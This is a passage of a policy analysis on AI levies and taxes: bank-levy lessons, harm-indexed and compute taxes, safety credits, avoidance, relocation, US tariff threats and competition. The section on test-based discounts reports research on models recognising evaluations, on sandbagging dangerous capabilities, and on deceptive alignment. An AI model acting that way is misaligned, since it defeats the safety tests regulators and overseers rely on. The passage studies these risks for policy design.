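Under a June 2026 FDIC proposal, large banks could also cut their premium rate by up to one basis point by taking steps that would make their failure easier to manage (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). For a bank that pays premiums on $500 billion, the discount would be worth up to $50 million a year. AI regulators could copy this discount more easily than the rest of the system, because they can check whether a company has taken such steps without knowing how likely it is to fail.

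### What European banks did about a tax on borrowing

By the end of 2012, 14 European Union countries had introduced levies on banks. Eleven taxed banks' debts, usually excluding insured deposits. A bank that relies heavily on borrowing can collapse after fairly small losses, so governments wanted to make borrowing more expensive and capital more attractive. The rates were low. In 2021, Britain charged 0.05% to 0.10% and Sweden 0.05%, according to the Tax Foundation's *Bank Taxes in Europe* (2021).

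In *Can taxes tame the banks?*, Devereux, Johannesen and Vella (2015) studied the accounts of more than 2,700 European banks from 2004 to 2012. They compared banks that faced a levy with banks that didn't, and banks facing high rates with those facing low ones. Banks responded to the levies by using more capital and less debt, as governments had intended, but they also bought riskier assets.

The study's main measure of safety was the regulatory capital ratio, which is a bank's capital divided by its risk-weighted assets. If a bank has €8 of capital for every €100 of assets, and the average risk weight is 50%, its ratio is 8 ÷ 50, or 16%. If the levy leads the bank to raise its capital to €9, the ratio rises to 18%. But if the bank also swaps some safe bonds for risky loans, so that the average weight rises to 53%, the ratio falls back to about 17% and half of the improvement is lost.

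The ratio rose by about 0.9 percentage points at banks that faced a levy, but riskier assets offset about half of the reduction in risk from borrowing less. When Devereux and colleagues allowed for different shocks in different regions of Europe, they found that the levies left total risk unchanged.

Risk weights are imperfect, and banks may manipulate them, so the researchers also looked at other signs of risk. Banks that faced a levy wrote off more bad loans, which supports the finding that they took more risk with their assets. But their share prices became less volatile, which suggests that total risk fell somewhat.

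This happened because the levy interacted with existing rules, which require banks to hold a minimum amount of capital for a given amount of risky assets. The levy encouraged banks to hold more capital, which left them further above the minimum, and they used some of that room to take risks that the levy didn't tax.

The published version of *Can taxes tame the banks?* also concludes that "any reduction in total risk" from the levies was concentrated among banks that posed little or no threat to financial stability. Banks with low capital ratios before the levy, which posed a greater threat, increased the risk of their assets more than others did, and in most of the calculations their total risk barely changed. Devereux and colleagues suggest that these banks may have expected a government bailout, which makes failure less costly to a bank's owners and lenders.

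Companies adjust whatever a levy doesn't measure. An AI levy that scored only the models on sale would give a lab a reason to keep its most dangerous model for internal research. If the score covered only biological weapons, a lab might move staff from studying loss of control to blocking questions about viruses. Devereux and colleagues recommend adjusting the bank levies for the riskiness of assets. A broader score would help with AI too. But while regulators already had risk weights for bank assets, nothing comparable exists for the ways an AI system might go wrong.

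The design also has to leave companies time to respond. Near the end of 2010, Austria passed a law that based its levy for 2011 to 2013 on banks' 2010 balance sheets. That made the revenue predictable, but a bank that became safer in 2011 still owed the same amount.

### A higher tax rate for a more harmful program

Reuven Avi-Yonah, a tax scholar at the University of Michigan, has proposed a tax close to the formula above. *Taxation of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (Avi-Yonah, Salama and colleagues, 2025) proposes treating an AI program as a legal person and taxing its income at a rate that rises with a harm index. The countries where the program's users live would collect the tax. The company that owns the program would first assess the harm, and the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would audit the result.

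The main examples are copyright infringement and false statements about people. Suppose the tax rate is 10% for a chatbot that gets 2% of its answers wrong and 30% for one that gets 6% wrong. If the chatbot earns $1 billion of taxable income, cutting its error rate from 6% to 2% saves the owner $200 million a year. Avi-Yonah and colleagues prefer this kind of tax to lawsuits because most people a chatbot defames can't afford to sue. They also want the tax to apply to each program separately, so the income from Google's other businesses doesn't affect the rate on its AI.

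Even these fairly simple harms are hard to score. A chatbot makes fewer mistakes on easy questions, so its owner would want to choose the questions. The chatbot could also lower its error rate by refusing to answer hard questions, which would make it less useful. And a program with no income would owe nothing, however harmful it was.

The index is modeled on the environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings that investors use to judge companies. These ratings are a poor precedent for a tax. Investors can consult several and make up their own minds, but a tax bill has to be based on one number, and the rating agencies often disagree. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared ratings from six agencies and found an average correlation of only 0.54, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

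The proposal would do little about catastrophes, and Avi-Yonah (2025) doesn't claim otherwise. *Can Tax Policy Help Us Control Artificial Intelligence?* covers only what he calls narrow AI, not systems that match or surpass human intelligence. One part of the plan could even increase catastrophic risk by encouraging owners to put each program in its own company with no other assets, as firms once did with asbestos. If the program then caused a disaster, the victims could claim only what that company owned.

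### Credits for safety research

In *Racing to Safety* (2026), Eyal-Cohen and Arbel argue that AI labs spend tens to hundreds of times as much on making systems powerful as on making them safe. They propose a tax credit for safety research and incentives for customers who buy secure AI products. They would also take back tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety work. An earlier draft also included escalating tax penalties, according to its abstract on TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel*.

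Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposes a tax credit worth 25% of what a company spends on AI security research and responsible development (*AI Security Tax Incentives Memo*, 2025). A lab that spent $200 million would get a $50 million credit. But a credit against income tax doesn't help a lab with no taxable profit unless the government pays it in cash or lets the lab save it for later.

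*Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) compares the idea to the tax credit that Congress created in 1983 for developing drugs for rare diseases. Drug companies already had plenty of money, but the credit changed what they spent it on. Arbel sees the same problem in how OpenAI allocated its compute. The company promised a safety team 20% of the compute it had secured, then gave the team 1% to 2%.

The comparison fails when the government has to check what it is paying for. A drug company eventually has to show regulators that its drug works. The tax scholar Narotzki points out in a review of the earlier draft that AI safety has no accepted measure of success, and that tax officials may lack the expertise to judge what companies tell them. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel would start with broad categories of spending that an auditor can verify, such as testing models against attacks, and refine them later.

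Arbel thinks the most serious objection to the credit is that safety work is hard to separate from ordinary development. He replies that labs already have every reason to spend on capabilities, so an elaborate scheme to divert a modest subsidy would make no economic sense. That may be true of elaborate schemes, but a lab could simply claim the credit for work it already planned to do. If half of the $200 million was ordinary product testing, the government would pay $25 million for no extra safety.

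The credit would also not restrain the race between labs. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel see it as an advantage that tax incentives can make safety research profitable "without making capability research unprofitable". In Gan's model, though, labs respond to more productive safety research by racing faster, which undoes part of the safety gain.

Taking back credits after an accident is a weak penalty on its own. A lab that had received $50 million in credits and caused $5 billion of harm would repay an amount equal to 1% of the damage, and a lab that had never done safety research would have no credits to repay. The surcharges in the earlier draft would apply to both labs.

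Arbel's credit for customers would work like a rebate on an energy-saving fridge. A business might get back 10% of what it spends on tokens from a certified model. Foreign developers might also seek certification so they could compete for American customers. But certifying a model would be harder than measuring a fridge's electricity use. Arbel's list of properties to certify includes resistance to *deceptive alignment*, which means that a model only appears to share its developer's goals. A model with that fault would tend to behave well during testing, which would make the fault hard to detect.

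### Discounts for passing tests

A government could instead base the discount on a model's test results, as in the exemptions that Faivre and Cen discuss. Such exemptions would target harm more precisely than a tax on all profits, but officials would have to keep updating the tests and watch for developers gaming them.

A pass mark creates problems even if nobody cheats. Suppose a lab saves $50 million when its model blocks at least 90% of dangerous requests in a test. A lab at 89% will work hard for one more point, a lab at 60% may not bother, and a lab at 95% gains nothing by reaching 99%. A sliding scale would reward all three for improving.

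A more basic problem is that, as Arbel notes, scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general capabilities, so a developer can present ordinary progress as progress on safety. If a levy were based on such a benchmark, a lab could lower its bill by training a more powerful model.

Models can also tell when someone is testing them. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models a mixture of test conversations and real ones. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the researchers' human baseline. Newer models may well be better at it. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would earn its developer a discount without being any safer.

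A model can also be made to hide a dangerous ability. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues instructed GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects. The models did so while keeping their normal scores on harmless ones. A dishonest developer could do the same if a lower score were worth tens of millions of dollars. The experiment doesn't show that models hide abilities on their own, because the researchers explicitly told them to.

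Honest testers may still disagree, because a model's results depend on how each tester uses it. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed techniques such as better prompts and access to software tools. Most improved results by as much as training with more than five times the compute would have. A skilled tester may therefore find a dangerous ability that another misses. If developers could choose their testers, the levy would give them a reason to hire less skilled ones.

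Time pressure also affects test results. ARI cites reports that OpenAI rushed its safety tests of GPT-4o in 2024 to keep its lead over competitors. An internal analysis after the launch found that the model exceeded OpenAI's own limit for harmful persuasion. A levy based on the first tests would have been too low, and it would have added to the pressure on OpenAI to rate the model as low-risk.

### Scoring disasters that haven't happened

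The FDIC could check its scores against real bank failures. In 2016, it began setting rates for established small banks with a statistical model of the chance that a bank would fail within three years (FDIC, *Assessments*, 2016). By then it had dealt with hundreds of failed banks in two crises. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes, and waiting for one would defeat the purpose of a charge meant to prevent them. Faivre and Cen call the probability and expected harm of such events "inherently speculative".

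Very few banks failed in the years before 2006, so the FDIC's model for the 2007 premiums estimated the chance of a more common event, that examiners would downgrade a bank within a year. An AI regulator could likewise try to predict security breaches or cases in which an AI model escaped its restrictions. But the FDIC already knew that banks with poor ratings failed more often. Nobody knows whether labs with many small incidents are the ones most likely to cause a catastrophe, because those labs may just be better at noticing incidents.

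If insurance were compulsory, private insurers would score the risk. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed compulsory insurance in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), along with extra damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. Suppose a fault causes a thousand minor accidents for every disaster, and a disaster would cost $500 billion. Charging an extra $500 million for each minor accident would make developers pay for the risk of a disaster before one happened.

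Weil's approach has an advantage over a tax on past harm, because a company can pay for a small accident but not for a catastrophe. An insurer would also have a reason to inspect developers closely, since its own money would be at stake. But the court would still have to estimate the one-in-a-thousand chance, and an insurer would know as little about it as a tax official. The insurer would also care only about losses up to the limit of its policy.

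### What a regulator could score now

Regulators don't need to know the probability of a catastrophe to check whether a company has taken sensible precautions. They could already base part of a levy on security, incident reports and audits:

| What earns a discount | What an inspector can check | What the score misses |
|---|---|---|
| Protection against theft | Whether a hired team can break in and copy a planted file | Harm from models that the developer releases or misuses |
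| Prompt incident reports | Dates, logs and whether the developer fixed the cause | Incidents that nobody noticed |
| Completed outside audits | Who did the work, what they had access to and whether the developer acted on it | Dangers that auditors don't know how to find |

Security is the easiest of these to grade. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes 38 ways to steal a model and five levels of protection. The lowest level should stop amateurs and the highest should withstand the most capable governments. An inspector could place a lab on that scale without deciding whether AI might escape human control.

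Charging labs for each incident they report would discourage reporting. If reporting an incident added $10 million to a lab's levy and the regulator had a 20% chance of discovering a hidden one, the penalty for hiding it would have to exceed $50 million to deter concealment, far more than the fines in New York's law. Regulators would do better to discount the levy for prompt reports and reserve heavy penalties for concealment.

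An audit discount should reward thorough work by auditors whom the regulator assigns, as in the Gujarat experiment, and not a favourable verdict.

Suppose every lab starts with a score of 1. Strong security lowers the score by 0.3, and prompt reporting and a thorough audit lower it by 0.1 each. At the 5% rate, a lab with $4 billion of compute would owe $200 million with no precautions and $100 million with all of them. The score can't fall below 0.5, because even the most careful lab creates dangers that nobody can measure yet. Because the levy is based on compute, it also covers models the lab keeps for itself.

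A saving of $100 million would pay for a lot of security and auditing, but it probably wouldn't persuade a lab to delay a model it expected to earn billions. Faivre and Cen also warn that companies may treat a tax as the price of permission to carry on, which is especially worrying when the harm is irreversible.

This is why bank regulators don't rely on premiums alone. A US bank that runs short of capital can't pay the highest rate and continue as before, because supervisors must take stricter action as its capital falls. An AI regulator could similarly set a minimum level of security that labs can't pay to avoid, and use the levy to reward labs that exceed it.

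## Avoidance, relocation and trade retaliation

A lab can lower a large levy by becoming safer, but it can also look for ways to owe less while its work stays just as dangerous. It might stay below the threshold, redefine what counts as a token, train its models in another country, or keep its AI in-house so there is no sale to tax. Its customers might run free models on their own machines. Even a tax that nobody can avoid may not last if another country threatens tariffs over it.

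### Staying just under a threshold

Britain's digital services tax has two thresholds, but only one gives companies much reason to stay small. The other exempts the first £25 million of British revenue, according to *Under threat* (2025), a briefing from the British think tank TaxWatch. A company that grows from £25 million to £26 million owes 2% of the extra million, or £20,000.

The worldwide threshold of £500 million is more like a cliff. A marketplace with £499 million in revenue, £200 million of it from Britain, owes nothing. If it brings in £2 million more abroad, it owes 2% of £175 million, or £3.5 million. At a profit margin of 30%, it would need almost £12 million of extra revenue to cover the tax, so it would do better to stop at £499 million than to grow to £510 million.

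Economists call the resulting cluster of companies just below a threshold *bunching*. *Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2018) describes a clear case in Spain, where a special unit of the tax authority keeps a closer watch on companies that report more than €6 million in revenue. Companies clustered just below that line even though tax rates are the same on both sides. The clustering was stronger in industries where sales leave more of a paper trail, probably because closer monitoring is more likely to uncover evasion there. The companies' accounts suggested that many were hiding sales rather than doing less business.

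The same could happen under laws such as New York's, where passing $500 million in revenue brings supervision as well as a fee. But the Spanish companies were much smaller, and a small company can more easily leave a sale off its books. A frontier developer close to $500 million is probably growing fast, and its investors want to see the revenue. The temptation to stay below the threshold would be far greater under the Sanders bill, because a company that reached $200 million in AI receipts would lose half its equity.

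A company with $900 million in revenue could also split into two companies with $450 million each. This works only if the law counts each company separately. Britain adds up the revenue of the whole group, and New York counts affiliates.

A regulator may want labs to stay below a compute threshold. A charge that starts at 10²⁶ operations has worked if a lab stops a training run at 9 × 10²⁵ to avoid it and the smaller model is less dangerous, but not if the lab then uses a second run to make that model as capable as the larger one would have been. California's SB 53 addresses this by counting later fine-tuning towards the same total, but no such rule can stop a lab from finding a way to train an equally capable model with less compute.

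### Redefining the taxed unit

A developer can easily reduce what it owes under a flat tax per token, because it decides how its model divides text into tokens. It could design its next model to use tokens twice as long and double its price per token. Customers would pay the same price for the same text, and the developer would owe half as much tax. Holtz-Eakin had this kind of problem in mind when he told Bloomberg Government that digital units can be "multiplied, divided, rearranged" without limit.

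Irwin and colleagues describe ways to cheat without redesigning anything. A model can usually split the same sentence into tokens in several valid ways, so a developer could bill its customer for the longest version and report the shortest to the tax authority. It could also omit from that report the hidden reasoning the model produces before answering.

These tricks don't work against a percentage tax on sales. At 3%, the tax on a $1,000 bill is $30 whether the bill lists one million tokens or two. But companies can still dispute what counts as AI revenue. One that sells a spreadsheet with a built-in AI assistant for $30 a month might claim that $28 of the price is for the spreadsheet.

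### Why companies paid the British tax

The British tax authority, HMRC, faces a similar problem with companies that sell both taxed and untaxed services. The UK government reports that HMRC found no avoidance or fraud in the first five years of the digital services tax. Its disagreements with companies mostly came from different readings of the law or honest mistakes. Setting up the tax cost £6.3 million, about £1.5 million less than planned, and the tax now raises £6.3 million in less than three days.

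HMRC was judging its own work and can't count avoidance it failed to notice, but the receipts support its account. The original forecast allowed for some loss from avoidance and error, and receipts still exceeded it. TaxWatch calculates that by 2024–25 they were nearly 60% higher than the Treasury had first expected. Rapid growth in online advertising could hide a little avoidance, but probably not much.

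One reason for the good record is that so few companies pay the tax. Figures obtained by TaxWatch show that HMRC looked at 101 groups and found 51 within the tax's scope. In 2023–24, 41 of them filed a return and 25 owed tax. Officials can deal with so few companies individually, and each group files only one return a year.

Revenue is also harder to disguise than profit. A company with £100 million in British sales could pay a sister company in a low-tax country £90 million to use a brand the sister company owns, and so report almost no profit in Britain. A tax on revenue would still apply to the full £100 million.

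The third reason is that the tax depends on where users are, so moving the head office or the servers doesn't reduce it. The law lets companies work out users' locations from information they already have. HMRC prepared plans for companies that refused to cooperate but hasn't needed them, because every company it identified paid promptly.

The low rate must have helped too. A company that earns £1 billion from British users can save at most about £20 million by avoiding a 2% tax. At 20%, it could save almost £200 million and would have much more reason to hire lawyers to find a way around the tax.

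A percentage tax on AI sales to a country's residents would share all of these features if it had a high threshold and a low rate. A tax on training compute would also have few payers, but it would depend on where the computers are. A risk-based levy would let companies dispute their risk scores, which are far easier to contest than sales figures.

Users have less reason to evade such a tax than they did in Uganda, where people owed the tax themselves and used VPNs to avoid it. Large customers are an exception. If a developer adds a 3% surcharge for British customers, a bank in London could buy its tokens through a subsidiary in New York. The law could base the tax on where the bank's employees are instead of where the invoice goes, but the developer would then have to find out where they are.

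### Moving training and data centres

Irwin and colleagues argue that if governments tax AI where the computers are, companies will run their models in low-tax countries. They prefer taxing each sale where the customer is, which would also raise money for countries without AI developers.

Training is even easier to move abroad than the computers that run the finished model for customers. A chatbot answers faster when it runs near its users, but training doesn't need to be near them. Suppose a training run costs $1 billion and one country taxes it at 10%. Training in a country without the tax saves $100 million, and the finished model is easy to bring back. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes about 13 minutes to transfer over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. By contrast, the lab could avoid a 10% tax on sales to British customers only by giving up those sales.

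Companies sometimes move computing work out of existing data centres because of tax. In 2009, shortly before launching its Azure cloud service, Microsoft moved the service out of its data centre in Washington state and blamed a change in local tax law.

Estimates of how often tax determines where a data centre is built vary widely. Virginia's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission estimated in *Data Center and Manufacturing Incentives* (2019) that the state would have lost 90% of the investment made by companies that received its data centre sales tax exemption if the exemption had not existed. *"But For" Percentages for Economic Development Incentives* (Bartik, 2018) reviewed research on many kinds of business and concluded that typical incentives change between 2% and 25% of location decisions. Data centres may well be more sensitive to tax than most businesses because they spend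 heavily on equipment that states would otherwise tax, but Virginia's figure is closer to an informed assumption than a measurement.

Both estimates are about American states, and leaving the country is harder. To move abroad, a company needs land, a lot of electricity, a government it trusts with its most valuable models, and advanced chips, whose export the United States can restrict. Existing data centres can't move in the short run, so a new tax would mostly affect where companies build the next ones.

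A small tax probably wouldn't have much effect even then. A 100-megawatt data centre running at full power all year would owe about $9.6 million under Virginia's electricity tax. Such a data centre can cost billions of dollars to build, including its chips.

Skilled staff can move as well. Irwin and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva as evidence that innovative companies prefer countries with lower taxes, but the study was about individual inventors and the top rate of income tax. Higher rates barely affected how many leading inventors stayed in their own country, but had a much larger effect on how many came from abroad. This matters to AI labs, which recruit worldwide, but it is weak evidence of where they would train their models.

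### What cloud companies can see

To tax training, a government needs to know that it happened. The largest cloud companies already distinguish training from ordinary use and record how much compute each customer uses, according to research by Heim and others that Irwin and colleagues cite. An auditor can use these records to estimate the size of a training run. For example, 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips working for 90 days at 40% of their top speed perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is less than a third of New York's threshold.

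A lab could spread its training across several cloud companies so that each saw only part of it. This is difficult because the chips have to exchange data constantly, and the companies could expose the split by sharing their records with the tax authority. A bigger problem is that a cloud company abroad might have no duty to report anything. Cloud records also don't show where the finished model's users will be, so a tax on use would require the developer's sales records.

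### Free models and in-house AI

Nobody keeps such records for a company that runs a downloaded model on its own chips. Irwin and colleagues call this a core problem for their token tax. They suggest creating an international register of advanced chips and building technology into the chips to report how owners use them. A register might reveal a bank with thousands of chips, but not someone with a gaming computer.

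A low tax gives companies little reason to switch to running a free model themselves. If a business spends $1 million a year on tokens, a 3% tax costs it at most $30,000, which wouldn't pay an engineer to maintain its own system. A 30% tax would cost up to $300,000, which might make switching worthwhile. So this kind of avoidance matters most when the tax is high enough to change how people use AI.

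Downloadable models are already popular, but many people use them through hosting companies, where a tax on sales could reach them. OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many AI models, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz analysed about 100 trillion tokens in *State of AI* (2025). By late 2025, roughly a third of the tokens on OpenRouter came from downloadable models. That figure excludes private use, which is much harder to count.

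Companies can also avoid tax by keeping AI in-house. The economist Ronald Coase pointed out in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) that a sales tax applies when one company buys from another but not when a company does the same work itself, which gives companies a reason to grow. An AI developer could open a law firm and sell finished contracts instead of the tokens that went into them. A bank could buy a copy of a model for a lump sum and use it as much as it liked.

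Britain's digital services tax offers a small test of Coase's point. Amazon owes the tax on the £15 commission when another shop sells a £100 watch through its site. If Amazon bought the watch for £85 and sold it for £100 itself, it would owe none. HMRC hasn't seen companies rearrange their business to avoid the tax. The likely reason is that Amazon would save only 30p per watch and would take on the risk of not selling it.

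The Casar bill covers some in-house use by counting certain transactions between related companies. Work that a single company does for itself is harder to tax because it has no price. Senator Wyden's staff would avoid this problem by taxing large data centres on their running costs, but this would not cover a small company's own servers.

### American tariff threats

Foreign pressure has ended more digital taxes than avoidance has. In 2019, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) began investigating France's tax under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows the United States to impose tariffs on countries that treat its companies unfairly. In January 2021, it decided that the taxes in Austria, India, Italy, Spain, Turkey and the United Kingdom also discriminated against American companies (USTR 2021).

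The United States then suspended its retaliation while governments negotiated a replacement, which would let countries tax part of the largest companies' profits based on where their customers were. Those talks have produced no agreement, according to ITIF (2026), which calls for a broader investigation. In early 2025, the Trump administration signalled that it would leave the deal. It also told officials to consider reopening the old cases and bringing a new one against Canada, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration warns France and other nations about tax on Big Tech*. Some countries had promised to repeal their taxes once the deal took effect, but there was no longer a deal to trigger those repeals.

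On 27 June 2025, Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital tax, three days before companies' first payments were due. Canada withdrew the tax that weekend to restart the talks, as Bloomberg Tax's *UK Stands by Digital Tax After Canada Bows to Trump Pressure* (2025) reports.

TaxWatch also attributes decisions in India and New Zealand to American pressure. India ended its 2% levy on online sales by foreign companies in August 2024 and its 6% levy on online advertising in April 2025. It ended the sales levy under an earlier understanding with Washington, before Trump returned to office, so tariff threats in 2025 can't have caused that decision. New Zealand dropped a bill for a tax that had never taken effect.

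The US also threatened measures other than tariffs. A draft of the 2025 US budget would have raised taxes on people and companies from countries with digital services taxes. Congress removed this "revenge tax", partly because the G7 countries had agreed to exempt American companies from another part of the global tax deal. In August 2025, Trump threatened to restrict exports of American chips to countries that kept their digital taxes. Such restrictions would be a serious problem for any country trying to build its own AI industry.

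### Britain's position in 2026

Britain kept its digital services tax, and US pressure grew. In April 2026, Trump said he would probably put a "big tariff" on the country if it didn't drop the tax (Alliance News, *Trump threatens "big tariff" on UK over digital tax*, 2026). The British Treasury replied that the tax was fair and proportionate (Bloomberg Tax, *UK Defends Digital Services Tax as Fair Amid Trump Tariff Threat*, 2026). The same week, US trade representative Jamieson Greer said his office had drafted possible action against several countries over digital trade barriers (Hubacker, *Digital services taxes target of draft Section 301 actions, USTR says*, 2026). In June, a day after the European Union ratified a trade deal with the United States, Trump threatened a 100% tariff on any country with a digital services tax (Stan, *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*,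 2026).

In August, Greer said the threat was "not a bluff". The Spectator Australia's *Will Britain back down on the digital services tax?* (2026) argued that Britain would probably have to give way, because the tax raises £944 million a year while British exports to the United States are worth about £200 billion. The export figure is misleading here because most of those exports are services, and a tariff applies only to goods. Britain sold the United States about £60 billion of goods in 2024, which is still more than sixty times what the tax raises.

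TaxWatch's figures show that 28% of the groups that paid the tax in 2023–24 had their headquarters outside the United States, contrary to the same article's claim that the companies paying it are all American. One British payer is the car marketplace Auto Trader. American companies probably still pay most of the money because they are the largest.

Britain's position has softened only slightly. In August, the government said it was willing to discuss the tax but would replace it only with a global solution (Kirkwood, 2026, *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*). By late October, talks on the tax had stalled and it was still in force.

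The threats may already have influenced another British tax. Ministers dropped a plan to raise taxes on large warehouses, and the head of a hospitality trade group says officials told him they feared a trade war over Amazon (Armstrong, 2026, *Warehouse tax 'dropped over fears of Trump trade war'*). His account is second-hand, and his members would have gained from the plan.

The most recent American move concerned a separate issue, excess manufacturing capacity. On 25 November 2026, USTR proposed tariffs on 14 economies, including tariffs of up to 15% on the EU. Britain wasn't on the list, and none of the tariffs had taken effect by 3 December, according to Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026).

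### Countries without a frontier developer

A country that hosts no frontier developer can tax the use of AI but not its training. Such a tax would hardly affect how foreign labs behave. If a country provides 3% of a lab's revenue, a 3% tax there takes only 0.09% of the lab's total revenue. The tax could still pay for a national institute that tests models.

The country would have to weigh that benefit against the risk of retaliation. Suppose the tax raises £150 million a year and an American tariff would cost the economy £10 billion. In financial terms alone, the tax is worth having only if the chance of that tariff is below 1.5%. British campaigners have nevertheless asked the government to keep the digital services tax and extend it to AI companies, in a letter published in Tax Justice UK's *Don't cave in to Trump on digital services tax* (2026).

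Irwin and colleagues think groups of countries could resist American pressure better than any one country alone, noting that the EU passed its privacy law and its AI Act despite American opposition. The G7's retreat on the global tax deal suggests that acting as a group isn't always enough, although the EU can pass common laws and the G7 can't.

Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation would rather extend value added tax to digital services that it doesn't yet cover. About 170 countries have such a tax, and it is harder to call discriminatory because domestic companies charge it too. But extending it would only raise money, not make AI safer.

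Replacing a tax with safety rules might not end the dispute either. Kirkwood suggests that Britain's online safety rules may annoy Washington even more than its tax does. Governments might also adopt AI taxes mainly to trade them away. Tax experts quoted in *Digital Services Taxes May Give Leverage In US Trade Deals* (Moroses, 2026) expected countries to offer to drop their digital taxes in return for better trade terms.

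### The United States

The United States hosts most frontier developers, so it could tax their training, chips and shares as well as their sales. Other governments would have little reason to retaliate if it taxed its own companies at home. The main danger would be relocation, which the government could reduce by charging American companies for training anywhere in the world. It already taxes some of the profits American companies earn through foreign subsidiaries.

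A lab could then avoid the charge only by ceasing to be an American company. Since 2004, US law has made that difficult for a company whose shareholders stay mostly the same. A founder could still start the next lab in another country, but the lab would need chips, and the US government has some control over who gets them.

An American charge would not cover Chinese developers. In Gan's race model, slowing one of three labs reduced risk only about a quarter as much as a common rule did. Slowing all the American labs should reduce risk more than slowing one, but the labs would have less reason to accept the charge if they expected a Chinese rival to catch up.

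## Effects on competition between AI companies

A charge that slows the leading labs gives their rivals a chance to catch up. A badly designed charge can instead help the leaders stay ahead, because their rivals may find it harder to pay. How much either effect matters depends on how far ahead the leaders are.

### Who sells AI in late 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic earn far more from AI than most of their competitors. The research organisation Epoch AI (2026) estimates that their combined annualised revenue grew from $30 billion in January to $105 billion in August. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Rojas (2026), in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*, reports that two companies share 70% of business spending on AI coding tools, and that one of them has most of the market. Coding is about a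 fifth of the $177 billion that Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimates businesses spent on deploying AI (*2026*, 2026).

The leaders can change places quickly. In October, Meta released its first frontier model, joining OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Patience (2026) in *Patience on AI*. On 30 November, customers of the model marketplace OpenRouter spent more on Google's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in 2026 (EconoTimes, *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter*, 2026). But Epoch AI finds that US companies have developed every frontier model since 2023, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average.

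Computing power is spread more widely among AI developers than sales are. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute, and the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. Developers rent much of their compute from cloud companies, and that market is concentrated. Amazon, Microsoft and Google received more than 60% of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025, according to the market researcher Synergy Research Group. All three also sell AI models or own part of a company that does.

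Google is Nvidia's best-established rival in chips, and designs its own AI processors with the chipmaker Broadcom. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Together they had as much computing power as 2 million Nvidia H100s, twice the previous quarter's total.

### How far behind the downloadable models are

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a few months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared their scores on 3 December and found that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed frontier. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own capabilities index, found an average gap of four months in early 2026.

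The gap between open-weight and closed models is wider for hacking, which matters more for safety. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) bases its estimate on the Chinese model GLM-5.3. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the British government's AI testing institute had put the gap at four to seven months in August.

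OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) shows that open-weight models handled 78% of tokens on its platform in late November, up from 31% a year earlier, but customers still spent nearly three-quarters of their money on closed models. Closed models therefore cost roughly eight to ten times as much per token on average. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, so they probably use open-weight models more than businesses elsewhere do.

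Patience argues that open-weight models limit what labs can charge even when few customers switch to them. If so, the leading labs can't easily pass a tax on to customers for simple work, and they can't raise prices much after a rival fails. They have more freedom to do both for work that requires the newest models.

### Three companies and three charges

Suppose an incumbent has revenue of $50 billion a year and spends $10 billion on compute. A challenger has revenue of $1 billion and spends all of it on compute, and a start-up has revenue of $20 million and spends $5 million. The table shows what three different charges would cost each company as a share of its revenue:

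| Charge | Incumbent | Challenger | Start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee of $50 million | 0.1% | 5% | 250% |
| 10% tax on compute | 2% | 10% | 2.5% |
| 2% tax on revenue above $500 million | about 2% | 1% | 0% |

A flat fee is hardest on small companies because they have fewer customers to spread it over. Consider an incumbent with 50 times as many customers as a challenger, where both earn $500 a year from each customer. An annual fee that costs the incumbent 50 cents per customer would cost the challenger $25, or 5% of its revenue, which could force it to close.

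The compute tax takes five times as large a share of the challenger's revenue as of the incumbent's, even though all three companies pay the same rate. A challenger has to pay for a competitive model before it has many customers, so its compute spending is high compared with its sales. The start-up pays a smaller share than the challenger because it doesn't train a large model.

Of the three, only the tax on revenue above $500 million takes a larger share from the incumbent than from the challenger, but it also has the weakest connection to danger. The challenger could spend its entire $1 billion on a reckless training run and still owe only $10 million.

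Whether a challenger survives a charge also depends on its cash. Suppose it has $400 million a year in costs besides compute, so it loses that much each year, and has $1.2 billion in the bank, enough to continue for three years. The compute tax would shorten that to 2.4 years and the flat fee to about 2.7, while the revenue tax would shorten it by less than a month. The challenger could raise more money, but only by giving investors a larger share of the company. An incumbent with a profitable business could pay the charge from its earnings.

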